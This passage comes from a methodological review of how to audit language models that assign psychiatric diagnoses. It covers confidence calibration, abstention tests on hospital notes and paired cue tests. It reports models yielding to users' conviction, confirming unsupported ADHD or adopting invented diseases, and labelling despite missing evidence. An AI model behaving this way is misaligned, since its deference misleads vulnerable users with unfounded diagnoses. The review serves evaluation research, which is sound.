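Models also seem to state mostly a narrow range of confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics questions from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%, and confidence was high for wrong answers too. Further training that rewarded accurate confidence lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but did not improve its AUROC, much like moving from a constant 90% to a constant 60%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training adjusting each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already produces it. A model that says "30%" once in a thousand answers therefore has little opportunity to learn when to say it.

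In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied the internal components of two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took factual questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the correct one, and asked again for its confidence. In some cases the stated confidence was much lower for the correct answer than for the wrong one. By tracing those cases, they found a small set of components that raise stated confidence. Adjusting these components reduced Llama's ECE from 0.570 to as little as 0.018. However, choosing the adjustment by ECE alone would have given a worse Brier score (0.161) than a milder adjustment did (0.146).

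Models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models were overconfident on logical reasoning but underconfident on easy estimation questions, where they reported 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. Their confidence changed with difficulty, but less than their accuracy did. Nazzal's results fit this pattern, with confidence near 80% on cases that the models nearly always got right. The extreme case is *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), in which a model making predictions from tables of clinical data reported about 86% confidence at roughly 50% accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.50. If stated confidence tends to stay around 80% or 90%, it will be most inflated where accuracy is lowest, which is likely to include hard tasks such as diagnosing a disorder from one short post. The user's own certainty may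 inflate it further, which Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested for adult ADHD in *When conviction outpaces evidence*.

### What counts as correct when clinicians disagree

All these measures require judging each label right or wrong, and in psychiatry that judgment is often debatable. Moon and colleagues asked two psychiatrists to review 16 confident errors by a version of DepressLLM that also explained its answers. Both psychiatrists agreed with the model rather than the questionnaire in 12 cases and disagreed with each other in the other four. In two of the 12, the person had scored 5 or 6 on the questionnaire, barely above the cutoff.

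This doesn't show that the model was well calibrated. The psychiatrists, who were members of the research team, reviewed only cases that counted as errors, so their review could only make the model look better. In several cases they accepted the label but thought the transcript did not justify such high confidence. One participant had spoken about a son who had died, and the psychiatrists thought the model had given too much weight to words of distress that anyone would use. In other cases they wanted lower confidence because the person had said little about their current mood.

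An auditor with several clinicians' labels for each text can compare the model's confidence with the share of clinicians who would give the label. If seven in ten would diagnose depression from a post, 70% is the best possible answer. The Brier score rewards it automatically, provided the auditor scores the model against a randomly chosen clinician. With $q$ as the share of clinicians who give the label and $c$ as the model's confidence, the expected score is

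$$(c - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

When seven of ten clinicians choose "depression" ($q = 0.7$), a confidence of 70% scores 0.21 and a confidence of 90% scores 0.25, where lower is better. Both scores include 0.21 from the clinicians' own disagreement, which no model can remove. If the auditor first reduces the ten opinions to a majority verdict of "depression", the 70% answer scores 0.09 and the 90% answer 0.01, so the model that matched the clinicians looks worse than the overconfident one. This is another reason to keep every annotator's original label.

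Clinicians disagree often enough to matter. Mohammadi and colleagues' two psychologists initially differed on 21 of 101 transcripts of interviews with volunteers, mostly over whether to propose any diagnosis. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 early-career clinicians rated symptoms in three simulated interviews, and pairs of them disagreed 35.5% of the time. With that many raters, an auditor could estimate fairly well the share of clinicians who would assign a single symptom. With two raters, the share for any one text can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, but the auditor can still average over many texts. For example, if a model assigns 50 labels with 90% confidence and clinicians assign those labels in 65% of their readings, the model is overconfident by 25 percentage points relative to the clinicians.

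The total also includes clinicians who find the text insufficient for a diagnosis. If eight in ten psychiatrists who read the invented post would decline to diagnose its writer, no diagnosis should get more than 20% confidence, even if a later interview would have convinced all ten.

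## Testing whether the model recognises missing information

When a text contains too little information for a diagnosis, a model can respond with a question or decline to give a label. Either response would help the writer of the invented post more than "major depressive disorder" with a low confidence figure. An auditor can test whether a model responds in these ways by holding back parts of a case and recording the model's output at each step.

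### Withholding information in known steps

The auditor divides a case into parts, has clinicians mark the part at which the evidence becomes sufficient for a diagnosis, and shows the model the parts one at a time. In this invented case, the evidence becomes sufficient to diagnose major depressive disorder at the third part.

| Step | New information | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three weeks of bad sleep | Ask |
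| 2 | Low mood, no pleasure, no appetite and exhaustion nearly every day of those weeks, and missed work | Ask |
| 3 | No past mania or psychosis, no drugs or alcohol, no medical cause | Diagnose |

At step 2 the patient has five symptoms and clear impairment, but nobody has ruled out a past manic episode, so the model should still ask about one. If the record ended there, the model should abstain.

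A model can fail this test in two ways. Presacan and colleagues call them under-abstention and over-abstention:

$$\text{under-abstention} = \frac{\text{insufficient cases diagnosed}}{\text{insufficient cases}}, \qquad \text{over-abstention} = \frac{\text{sufficient cases abstained on}}{\text{sufficient cases}}$$

Neither rate is meaningful without the other, because a program could eliminate under-abstention by never diagnosing anyone, or over-abstention by diagnosing everyone. A program that abstained on a random 30% of cases would have an under-abstention rate of 70% and an over-abstention rate of 30%. The two rates add up to 100% for any program that abstains at random, so a sum close to 100% means that a model's abstentions have little to do with the evidence.

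Prompting a model to check for missing information can reduce overconfident answers but also make it abstain on complete cases, so a test should measure both. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) tested a prompt in general medicine that made four models list the evidence present and missing before they answered. Gemini 3.5 Flash's share of unsafe, overconfident answers fell from 80.7% to 50.7%, but its share of correct diagnoses on complete cases also fell, from 75% to 17%, because it abstained on 82% of them. GPT-5.5's overconfident answers fell from 46.3% to 27.0%, while its correct diagnoses fell by only two percentage points. Averaged over the four models, the reduction in overconfident answers was 24.7 points when GPT-5.4-nano judged the answers and 13.1 when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same ones.

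### How Safe-Psych works

Safe-Psych applies the stepwise test to its 1,048 Romanian hospital notes. Each note has three to five sections, always in the same order: presenting symptoms, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, a psychologist's examination (usually with test scores), and other relevant diagnoses such as epilepsy. Psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which there is enough information for a diagnosis. The model should ask for more information until it reaches that section, and diagnose from then on. If the whole note is insufficient, the model should ask until the last section and then abstain.

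Presacan and colleagues tested nine models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral 3.1 24B, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), and two models with medical training, MedGemma 27B and Med42-v2-8B. They used four prompt settings.

| | Prompt requests a diagnosis | Prompt also permits other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole note at once | Give a diagnosis and ICD-10 code | Diagnose only if the evidence is sufficient, otherwise abstain |
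| One section at a time | The same request at every step | Diagnose if the evidence is sufficient, otherwise ask for what is missing, and abstain at the end if necessary |

In the section-by-section settings, a diagnosis ended the test. A question brought the next section, whatever the model had asked about.

GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply committed to a diagnosis and whether it requested specific information. Fixed rules then assigned each reply an action based on those two judgments.

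| Diagnosis in the reply | Specific request for information | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to an answer, even a provisional one | No | Diagnosing |
| Commits to an answer | Yes | Asking |
| Lists alternatives or names nothing | Yes | Asking |
| Lists alternatives or names nothing | No | Abstaining |

Under the second rule, a reply that gives "moderate depressive episode" and adds that the history of earlier episodes would show whether it is recurrent counts as asking for the missing information. A patient would read that reply as a diagnosis, so the published figures probably understate how often the models named a disorder too soon.

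To check the judge, people labeled 149 replies, many of them deliberately borderline. GPT-5.4 did best of the five candidate judges on these replies, with an average F1 of 0.84 across the three actions. Adding it to the three human raters lowered their agreement (kappa) only from 0.89 to 0.86. GPT-5.4 also judged its own replies in the main test, but questions this narrow leave less room for favoritism than a rating of quality would.

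### Most models diagnosed the insufficient notes

When the models were given the whole note and could abstain, most still gave a diagnosis for more than 60% of the insufficient notes. Gemma 3 27B did so for over 90%. Mistral 3.1 24B abstained much more often, including on nearly 60% of the notes that the psychiatrists had found sufficient. Presacan and colleagues ran four of the models five times each and obtained these averages:

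| Model | Under-abstention | Over-abstention | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 24.0% | 58.3% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 14.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.0% | 20.7% | 89.7% |
| Med42-v2-8B | 91.6% | 4.8% | 96.4% |
| Any program that abstains at random | | | 100% |

All four sums are close to 100%, which is a poor result. If every reply was either a diagnosis or an abstention, GPT-5.4 abstained on 30% of the insufficient notes and 14% of the sufficient ones, so it did respond to missing information, but weakly. Med42's difference of less than four percentage points could easily be chance, given how few notes were insufficient. Mistral and GPT-5.4 have almost the same sum, so they separated the two kinds of note about equally well, but Mistral abstained far more often on both.

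An abstention from these models is therefore weak evidence that a note lacks information. Among 1,000 similar notes, about 90 would be insufficient. GPT-5.4 would abstain on 27 of those and on 132 of the other 910, so only 17% of its abstentions would be on insufficient notes. The figure for Mistral would be 11%, compared with 9% for notes picked at random.

Some of the over-abstention may be reasonable. The prompt told the models to abstain if the evidence was "consistent with multiple plausible diagnoses", and the two psychiatrists chose different ICD-10 codes for about a fifth of the notes that both found sufficient. A model that followed the instruction literally could abstain on many of those notes.

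Medical training did not help. Med42 and MedGemma had high under-abstention, seldom asked for information, and were among the least accurate of the nine models. Med42's small size may explain its results, but MedGemma 27B is as large as the bigger Gemma 3 model and larger than Mistral.

Longer reasoning did not solve the problem either. In the section-by-section setting with permission to abstain, Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 24.2% of the insufficient notes without reasoning, 18.9% with up to 128 reasoning tokens and 23.2% with up to 2,048. The largest difference is about five notes. Over-abstention stayed high throughout and was 71.4% with the longest reasoning. More reasoning made the diagnoses more accurate, so it seems to have helped the model choose between disorders but not decide whether to name one.

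### Asking too little and stopping too soon

After reading the first section, the psychiatrists nearly always wanted more information. The plain section-by-section prompt mentioned that more information might become available, but it asked only for a diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral still requested specific information in over half of the notes where the psychiatrists needed it. GPT-5.4 did so in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42 in fewer than a tenth. Models that asked early did not always abstain later. Claude Opus 4.6 was still among the models with high under-abstention in the section-by-section test, even when it was allowed to abstain.

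Most diagnoses under the plain prompt were premature. When the models were allowed to ask and abstain, they made more diagnoses on time but also missed more. Premature diagnoses were less accurate than those made on time, whether the team compared exact ICD-10 codes, broader categories or whole groups of disorders. This does not prove that waiting would have corrected them. A diagnosis ended the test, so the two sets of diagnoses come from different notes, and the notes with premature diagnoses may have been harder. Comparing settings gives more convincing evidence because it uses the same collection of notes. The models were clearly less accurate when they received a note in sections, and could stop early, than when they saw all of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model with whole notes and lost the most accuracy when it received them in sections.

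When GPT-5.4 had the whole note and was allowed to abstain, its diagnoses matched the exact code 40.5% of the time and the broad group 85.8% of the time, so about three-quarters of its wrong codes were still in the right group. Its match rate was close to the psychiatrists' rate of agreement with each other for broad groups, but only about half their rate for exact codes.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models in general medicine. It gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B 50 synthetic cases, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence, without revealing how much was hidden. The models could diagnose, ask for one more item or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 combinations of case and evidence level, the three models did not all choose the same action. Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases both with 75% of the evidence and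 with all of it. Qwen still asked for more in half of the cases when it had all the evidence.

Asking also had limited benefit. When Qwen chose which item to see, it went on to diagnose in 67.6% of cases, compared with 57.1% when it saw a random item, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Its diagnoses were right about equally often, 64.8% of the time with its own choice and 66.7% with the random one. Yang and Wu had no reference for when the evidence was sufficient, so their results can't be converted into rates of under- and over-abstention.

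How often a model answers prematurely also depends on whether the question suggests danger. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on health questions that physicians thought needed more context. The models answered prematurely in 73% to 96% of cases when the question contained no sign of danger, and in 5% to 36% when it suggested an emergency. The invented post about bad sleep contains no sign of danger. An auditor who tests only posts about suicide could therefore conclude that a model is cautious even if it would label almost anyone who reports a few bad weeks.

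### How far the Safe-Psych results reach

Only 9% of the notes were insufficient, probably because of how the team selected them. From more than 100,000 notes, they kept those that mentioned both psychiatric and psychological examinations, ordered them by length and took the first 1,100. Routine notes may well contain less information, in which case a model that behaves like GPT-5.4 would give many more unsupported diagnoses in ordinary use.

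The published 95% interval for GPT-5.4's under-abstention is 68% to 72%, but it covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same notes. For new notes of the same kind, the range is about 60% to 78%. The psychiatrists' disagreements over which notes were insufficient add to this uncertainty.

All the notes came from one hospital, and about 77% of the patients were women. The models read English versions of the Romanian notes, translated by another language model. The translations scored well when the team translated them back and compared them with the originals, but small changes in translating words such as "possibly" could affect whether a note seems conclusive.

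Safe-Psych also can't show whether a model asks good questions, because the model receives the next section whatever it asks. *DIPSY* (2026) describes a test closer to a real interview. The model questions a simulated patient, reports its candidate diagnoses at every turn and decides when to stop. It then submits a diagnosis with a checklist of the evidence.

### GPT-5.1 and 108 clinicians on 100 symptoms

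*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, published in July 2026, seems to show the opposite pattern, with a model more cautious than clinicians. Ten models and 108 mostly early-career clinicians assessed three interviews in which an actor portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia. They rated 100 symptoms in the AMDP system, a checklist common in German-speaking psychiatry, as absent, present or not assessable. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the reference ratings. They and the clinicians watched video, while the models read transcripts.

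The detailed comparison covers only GPT-5.1, which the team chose from ten models because it did best on these same interviews. The model received the AMDP definitions, and the team took the majority answer from three runs. Its accuracy was 72%, compared with an average of 68% for the clinicians. Choosing the model this way biases its score upward, so the difference is not good evidence that GPT-5.1 is better than the clinicians.

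GPT-5.1 and the clinicians differed most clearly in their use of "not assessable". Rating nine of the symptoms, such as motor restlessness and blunted affect, requires watching the patient. Over the three interviews, GPT-5.1 rated these symptoms "not assessable" in 17 of 27 ratings, while the clinicians' most common rating was never "not assessable". On the other 91 symptoms, which the team considered assessable from text, the gap was smaller but still statistically significant. GPT-5.1 used "not assessable" in 19.4% of ratings, and it was the clinicians' most common rating in 11.4%.

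The clinicians' error counts again use their most common rating, which is more accurate than a typical clinician's.

| Error, over 300 ratings | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Gave "present" or "absent" where the experts chose "not assessable" | 33 | 44 |
| Gave "not assessable" where the experts chose "present" or "absent" | 37 | 5 |
| Confused "present" and "absent" | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 69 |

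The clinicians' main error was to infer an answer when the interview didn't provide one. They also made 17 errors on symptoms that the experts considered absent, and in 14 of these they called the symptom "present". GPT-5.1 called only nine absent symptoms "present", but it called 28 "not assessable".

These counts can be converted into Safe-Psych's under-abstention and over-abstention rates. The published figures imply that the experts considered between 66 and 70 of the 300 ratings not assessable. GPT-5.1 gave a definite answer to about half of those, so its under-abstention rate was roughly 50%. Its over-abstention rate was about 16%. The clinicians' under-abstention rate was about 65% and their over-abstention rate about 2%. The two rates add up to nearly the same total for GPT-5.1 and the clinicians, so GPT-5.1 was more inclined to abstain but no better at telling which symptoms could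 be assessed from the interview. It still gave 33 unsupported definite answers on unassessable symptoms. Of these, 23 were "absent", which suggests that it sometimes treated a symptom as denied when the interview hadn't covered it.

### Why the two results differ

GPT-5.1's under-abstention rate of about 50% is lower than that of most models in Safe-Psych, but the gap is smaller than "the model was more cautious" suggests. The studies used different models, so some of the difference may be due to the models rather than the tasks. The study designs also differ in at least three ways that could affect the results.

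AMDP raters can choose "not assessable" like any other rating, and a model that chooses it has completed the task. In Safe-Psych, a model that abstains has to leave out the diagnosis and code that the prompt mentions first. There is some evidence that providing an explicit option to abstain helps. Machcha, Yerra and Gupta (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that adding one to medical questions increased abstention far more than altering the questions did. But models often don't use one. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues replaced the right answer to medical multiple-choice questions with "I abstain", and models almost never chose it. When Handler and colleagues also removed the right answer, their five models still picked a wrong one about 70% of the time, although the instructions allowed them to abstain.

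The second difference is that one study asked about symptoms and the other about diagnoses. idw's press release on the AMDP study, *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment*, stresses that the study's accuracy figures don't apply to diagnoses. An interview may contain nothing about a particular symptom, which makes the gap easy to notice. But a psychiatric note nearly always contains something that fits some disorder, and the missing information may be an exclusion that nobody mentioned. In *MentalBench*'s open cases, proprietary models often settled on one disorder even when the deciding fact was missing.

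*ClinTraceBench* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It asked four models about single facts missing from a set of medical dialogues. The models abstained on 70% to 91% of the questions when given all the dialogues and on 88% to 99% when given only the most recent visit, so the extra text made unsupported answers more common. However, all 1,500 questions were unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would have had a perfect score. In the EviDial audit, GPT-5-mini rarely abstained on single-symptom questions when asked directly, so asking about a single symptom doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain when it should.

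The third difference, between transcripts and video, may account for more of the gap than the nine observable symptoms do. Tone of voice, pace and facial expression can help a rater judge many other symptoms. The experts may have rated a symptom absent because they watched the patient and saw no sign of it. Someone who read only the transcript and called that symptom "not assessable" would then be right about the text, but would count as wrong against the experts' ratings. Some of GPT-5.1's 28 errors on absent symptoms could be of this kind.

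When clinicians also had to rely on typed messages, they were more cautious than the model. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, clinicians left about half of the assessment topics "unclear" or "not addressed" after interviewing a simulated patient, substantially more than the model did after its own interviews. This is weak evidence because there were only 16 interviews, and the clinicians may have asked about fewer topics. In a better test, clinicians would rate the AMDP transcripts without the video, and one model would rate the symptoms and give a diagnosis from the same text, with "not assessable" as an option for both tasks.

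## Testing whether cues that are not evidence change the label

Besides withholding facts, an auditor can add something that isn't evidence and see whether the label changes. Suppose the invented post had ended with "I'm sure this is depression." That sentence reports no new symptom, duration or impairment, so a model that declined to diagnose the original post should also decline to diagnose the longer one.

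In this paired test, the auditor changes one detail that should not affect the label, keeps the clinical facts fixed, and compares the model's labels for the two versions. Each text serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty between posts don't distort the comparison. The auditor also doesn't need a reference diagnosis, because a label that depends on an irrelevant detail is a problem whether or not the writer is ill.

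### When only the user's conviction grows

Qin and colleagues tested this in a study of adult ADHD, published in November 2026, using 24 scenarios that each started with one short complaint. The full story pointed towards ADHD in eight scenarios, never contained enough for a diagnosis in another eight, and pointed to something else, such as sleep deprivation or anxiety, in the remaining eight. Each scenario then continued in two ways over five turns. The user added clinical facts in the evidence arm, and only became more certain of having ADHD in the conviction arm.

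One scenario begins with procrastination during boring tasks. In the evidence arm, the user then says that the problem is limited to those tasks, that they had no similar problem in childhood, and that it doesn't affect their daily life. In the conviction arm, the same user reports a positive online screening result at Turn 2, identifies with ADHD content at Turn 3, grows more certain at Turn 4, and asks the chatbot to confirm the diagnosis at Turn 5. The only clinical complaint is still the procrastination.

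The team gave every turn to GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Doubao Seed2.1 through their consumer interfaces and ran the experiment twice, collecting 1,440 replies in total. Two trained raters looked for "diagnostic boundary failure", meaning a reply that conveyed more diagnostic certainty than the information so far supported. A reply failed if it presented ADHD as established, treated a screening result as a diagnosis, accepted the user's conviction in place of evidence, kept ADHD as the explanation despite a clear alternative, or endorsed self-management for an unconfirmed diagnosis.

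Boundary failures occurred in 22.2% of replies in the conviction arm and 9.6% in the evidence arm. The two arms began at almost the same rate because their first turns were identical.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary failure, evidence arm | 9.0% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| Boundary failure, conviction arm | 9.7% | 13.9% | 20.1% | 29.2% | 38.2% |
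| Unsupported confirmation of ADHD, conviction arm | 4.9% | 9.0% | 15.3% | 23.6% | 33.3% |

The failure rate had already tripled by Turn 4, before the user asked for confirmation. The Turn 5 figures are harder to interpret because the published counts overlap. Raters judged 120 of the 144 replies appropriately bounded but also counted 48 as unsupported confirmations, so at least 24 replies received both codes.

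| Model | Boundary failure, evidence arm | Boundary failure, conviction arm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 6.7% | 15.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.2% | 20.8% | 2.3 |
| Doubao Seed2.1 | 12.9% | 30.8% | 2.4 |

Doubao failed most often in both arms, but all three models failed slightly more than twice as often in the conviction arm. The differences between models in this effect were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

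### What the objections leave standing

The clinical facts differ between the arms, so the headline comparison of 22.2% with 9.6% is not a pure paired test. In many scenarios the evidence arm included reasons to doubt ADHD, which would lower its failure rate whatever the effect of conviction. Comparing Turn 1 with later turns within the conviction arm is cleaner. The failure rate quadruples there, but a model also has more ways to fail in later turns, because it can overrate a screening result only after someone has mentioned it. Unsupported confirmation of ADHD was possible at every turn, and it rose from 4.9% to 33.3%.

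By Turn 5, the conviction prompts were also longer, averaging 105.6 words compared with 67.0 in the evidence arm, and they named ADHD about six times rather than once. Length alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the evidence prompts grew from 15.6 to 67.0 words with little change in the failure rate. Repetition of "ADHD" is harder to rule out, so the experiment shows that this kind of message leads to more unsupported labels, but not whether the user's certainty or the repeated word is responsible. All 24 scenarios used the same script for Turns 2 to 5, so another way of expressing conviction might have a larger or smaller effect.

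A positive screening result carries some information. Qin and colleagues cite primary-care data in which only 12% to 22% of people who screened positive on a common ADHD questionnaire had the disorder. That is enough to suggest an assessment, and their standard allowed models to call ADHD possible on that basis, but it isn't enough to call ADHD established. The screening result appeared at Turn 2, so it can't easily explain why the failure rate doubled between Turns 2 and 4.

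The research team set the standard without an outside panel, and the raters could often tell from a reply which arm it came from. The raters agreed well (kappa 0.82), but they may have shared expectations. A more lenient clinician would count fewer failures, but the shift in the replies doesn't depend on the threshold for failure. On a five-point scale of how strongly a reply attributed the complaint to ADHD, the median for the eight scenarios with too little evidence rose from "insufficient evidence" to "likely" in the conviction arm and stayed at "insufficient evidence" in the evidence arm.

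Finally, each turn was a new chat containing everything the user had written so far but none of the model's earlier replies, which isolates the effect of the user's words. In a real conversation, an early cautious reply might lead to more cautious replies later, or an early concession might lead to further ones. The 38.2% therefore does not estimate how often a long chat ends in an unsupported label.

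### A scan that nobody supplied

The person who writes the prompt can also introduce a misleading cue. For example, mentioning a brain scan that was not provided lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's calibration error. In the larger experiment that produced this result, Vu and Balloccu tested 12 open vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on records of people with and without major depression. They removed obvious giveaways, such as suicidal thoughts, from the records. The first prompt contained only the record. The second added the false statement that the model was also getting the person's MRI data. The third added a picture of the scan, the fourth added measurements of brain regions, and the fifth replaced the picture with an unrelated image, such as a photograph of a dog.

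Ten of the 12 models labeled more people as depressed when the prompt mentioned the absent scan. The counts below come from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Patients labeled depressed, of 701 | Healthy controls labeled depressed, of 1,071 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58 → 437 | 0 → 62 | 0.15 → 0.73 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 23 → 252 | 0 → 98 | 0.06 → 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 564 → 623 | 97 → 152 | 0.83 → 0.84 |
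| Qwen3-VL-2B | 279 → 115 | 42 → 4 | 0.55 → 0.28 |

For the two smallest models in the table that gained, the cue looks like an improvement. They had almost never diagnosed depression from the record alone, so pushing them towards that label corrected many more answers than it made wrong. Ministral's expected calibration error fell from 0.361 to 0.199 and its Brier score from 0.354 to 0.219. Supplying the scan picture and measurements lowered its calibration error only slightly further, to 0.183. F1 is a poor way to detect such a cue. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 barely changed, even though it mislabeled over 50% more controls.

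The benefit of the scan mention also depends on how common depression is. About 40% of this sample had depression. In a group of 1,000 people where only 50 (5%) had it, Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the scan mention would correctly label about 31 people as depressed and wrongly label about 55. Without the mention, it would find only four of the 50 but would probably wrongly label almost nobody as depressed.

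In tests with control prompts, the medical content of the cue seemed to matter. Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached an F1 of 0.70 when the prompt falsely stated that functional MRI data were available, close to its result with the original wording. With a sentence about the weather instead, its F1 was 0.06, lower than with no extra sentence. However, in a small test on 15 patients, the neutral phrase "Data is provided below" also raised the predicted probability of depression, so the effect isn't specific to scans.

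Replacing the scan with an unrelated picture did not consistently reduce performance, so the models probably did not rely much on what the scan showed. Earlier research on the same cohort also gives little reason to expect a large benefit from real scans, since the best machine-learning model using brain imaging and other markers reached 62% accuracy.

Vu and Balloccu repeated the test on OASIS-3, a dataset of 487 people with cognitive decline and 849 without. Mentioning the scan raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's F1 from 0.26 to 0.59, but several models that had done well with the record alone got worse. All 12 models have open weights and at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to commercial chatbots.

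### When a patient names the wrong disease

The ADHD script combined a suggested diagnosis with other pressures, which a test from general medicine separates more carefully. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 cases rewritten in the first person. After each model listed its five most likely diagnoses, a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. This diagnosis could be a close alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or a disease the researchers had made up.

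On average, the models adopted the patient's belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was a close alternative. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted close alternatives in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. The made-up diseases are the clearest test, because a patient's belief can't be even weak evidence for a disease that doesn't exist. Gemma 3 27B adopted them in 50.0% of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

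Manoranjan and colleagues also included a simulated patient who expressed doubt without naming a disease, which was enough to change the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Another simulated patient asked a neutral question. This usually had little effect, but GPT-5.6 Luna still changed 19.5% of the diagnoses to which it had given its highest confidence rating. Without these two controls, an audit could attribute changes to a suggested diagnosis when any objection, or simply another turn, would have caused them. The same caution applies to psychiatric labels, but the rates may differ.

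### Age, sex, race and other personal details

Personal details are harder to test because some of them are clinically relevant. Anorexia is more common in women, for example, so a patient's sex can reasonably affect which disorders a clinician considers, but it can't substitute for a missing symptom.

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten older model configurations, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,152 generated case descriptions. The descriptions combined clinical text with headers that varied gender, race or ethnicity, age, income, English proficiency and urban or nonurban residence. Half described unmistakable anorexia and half were ambiguous. The models had to name the single most likely diagnosis for each case.

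The header made almost no difference in the clear cases, nearly all of which the models labeled anorexia. In the ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed major depression in 24.8% of cases with White patients, 62% with Black patients and 71% with Latine patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of cases with Asian patients and 25.4% of those with White patients. All ten configurations diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients.

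The size of these differences needs checking before anyone relies on it. White women received no depression labels in 720 answers, which implies a rate of about 50% for White men. Among men, the odds of a depression label were about half as high for Black patients as for White ones, so the higher overall rate for Black patients came entirely from the women. The models could have produced such extreme reversals, but so could differences in the clinical text used for some groups. McCalla and colleagues report that the text was identical within every matched pair. Yet in one of their examples of ambiguous wording, the patient seems preoccupied with food intake and worries about gaining weight, while in another the patient denies this preoccupation. Comparing the texts in the published collection would settle the question.

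A smaller study, *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), found more stable labels. It gave four models ten psychiatric cases in which the patient's race was omitted, implied or stated. According to McCalla and colleagues' summary, the diagnoses stayed fairly stable, but the treatment advice got worse when the case implied or stated race. This is compatible with their own finding that labels for clear cases hardly changed. An audit restricted to clear cases could easily miss an effect.

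The way a prompt conveys a personal detail can also affect the model's answers. In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026), GPT-4o read ADHD symptoms and had to link each to a woman, a man or an unrelated word. It generally chose the female option more often when the options were the words "women" and "men" than when they were female and male first names. The task measured associations, not diagnoses, but the result is a good reason to test both stated identities and names.

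Some apparent effects of personal details are just the model's sensitivity to changes in wording. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answers to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions, and rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%. When the team reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice against a rewording baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant, and none of the five involved gender. A count of changed answers therefore needs to be compared with the count from rewording alone. The reanalysis used only 100 cases, so it doesn't rule out an effect of gender.

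### Building pairs from an auditor's own texts

An auditor should start with texts from the intended use, including many that clinicians found insufficient or ambiguous. Clinicians should agree beforehand that the planned change to the text shouldn't affect the label. For instance, mentions of coping or family support are unsuitable cues because they are relevant to impairment.

Each text then needs several versions. For the invented post about the house move, they could add the following sentences.

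| Added sentence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "I'm sure this is depression." | The cue |
| "My sister is sure this isn't depression." | Whether naming the disorder is enough |
| "I'm writing this on my phone." | Whether any extra sentence changes the label |
| "I've also felt low nearly all day since the move." | Whether real evidence has an effect |

The last version should make depression more plausible, though the post would still not support a diagnosis. It keeps the test from rewarding a model that ignores every change. The auditor should also run the original post twice to see how often the label changes for the same text. In the ADHD study, the boundary-failure code differed between identical prompts in 7% to 13% of cases, depending on the model.

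If the cue replaces words instead of adding a sentence, the comparison should be a rewording of about the same size, because Yang and colleagues found that changing more of the text changed more answers even when the meaning stayed the same. A program should confirm that nothing else differs between the versions. The single ADHD script illustrates why several wordings of each cue are better than one.

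### Analysing the pairs

Suppose an auditor tests 100 posts and gets these invented results:

| | With the cue: depression | With the cue: no depression |
|---|---|---|
| **Original: depression** | 26 | 4 |
| **Original: no depression** | 16 | 54 |

The label changed for 20 posts, which gives a flip rate of 20%. Sixteen posts gained the label and four lost it, so the net shift is 12 percentage points towards depression. The exact McNemar test, which Manoranjan and colleagues also used, looks only at the posts that changed. If the cue had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. With $b$ as the larger of the two counts and $c$ as the smaller,

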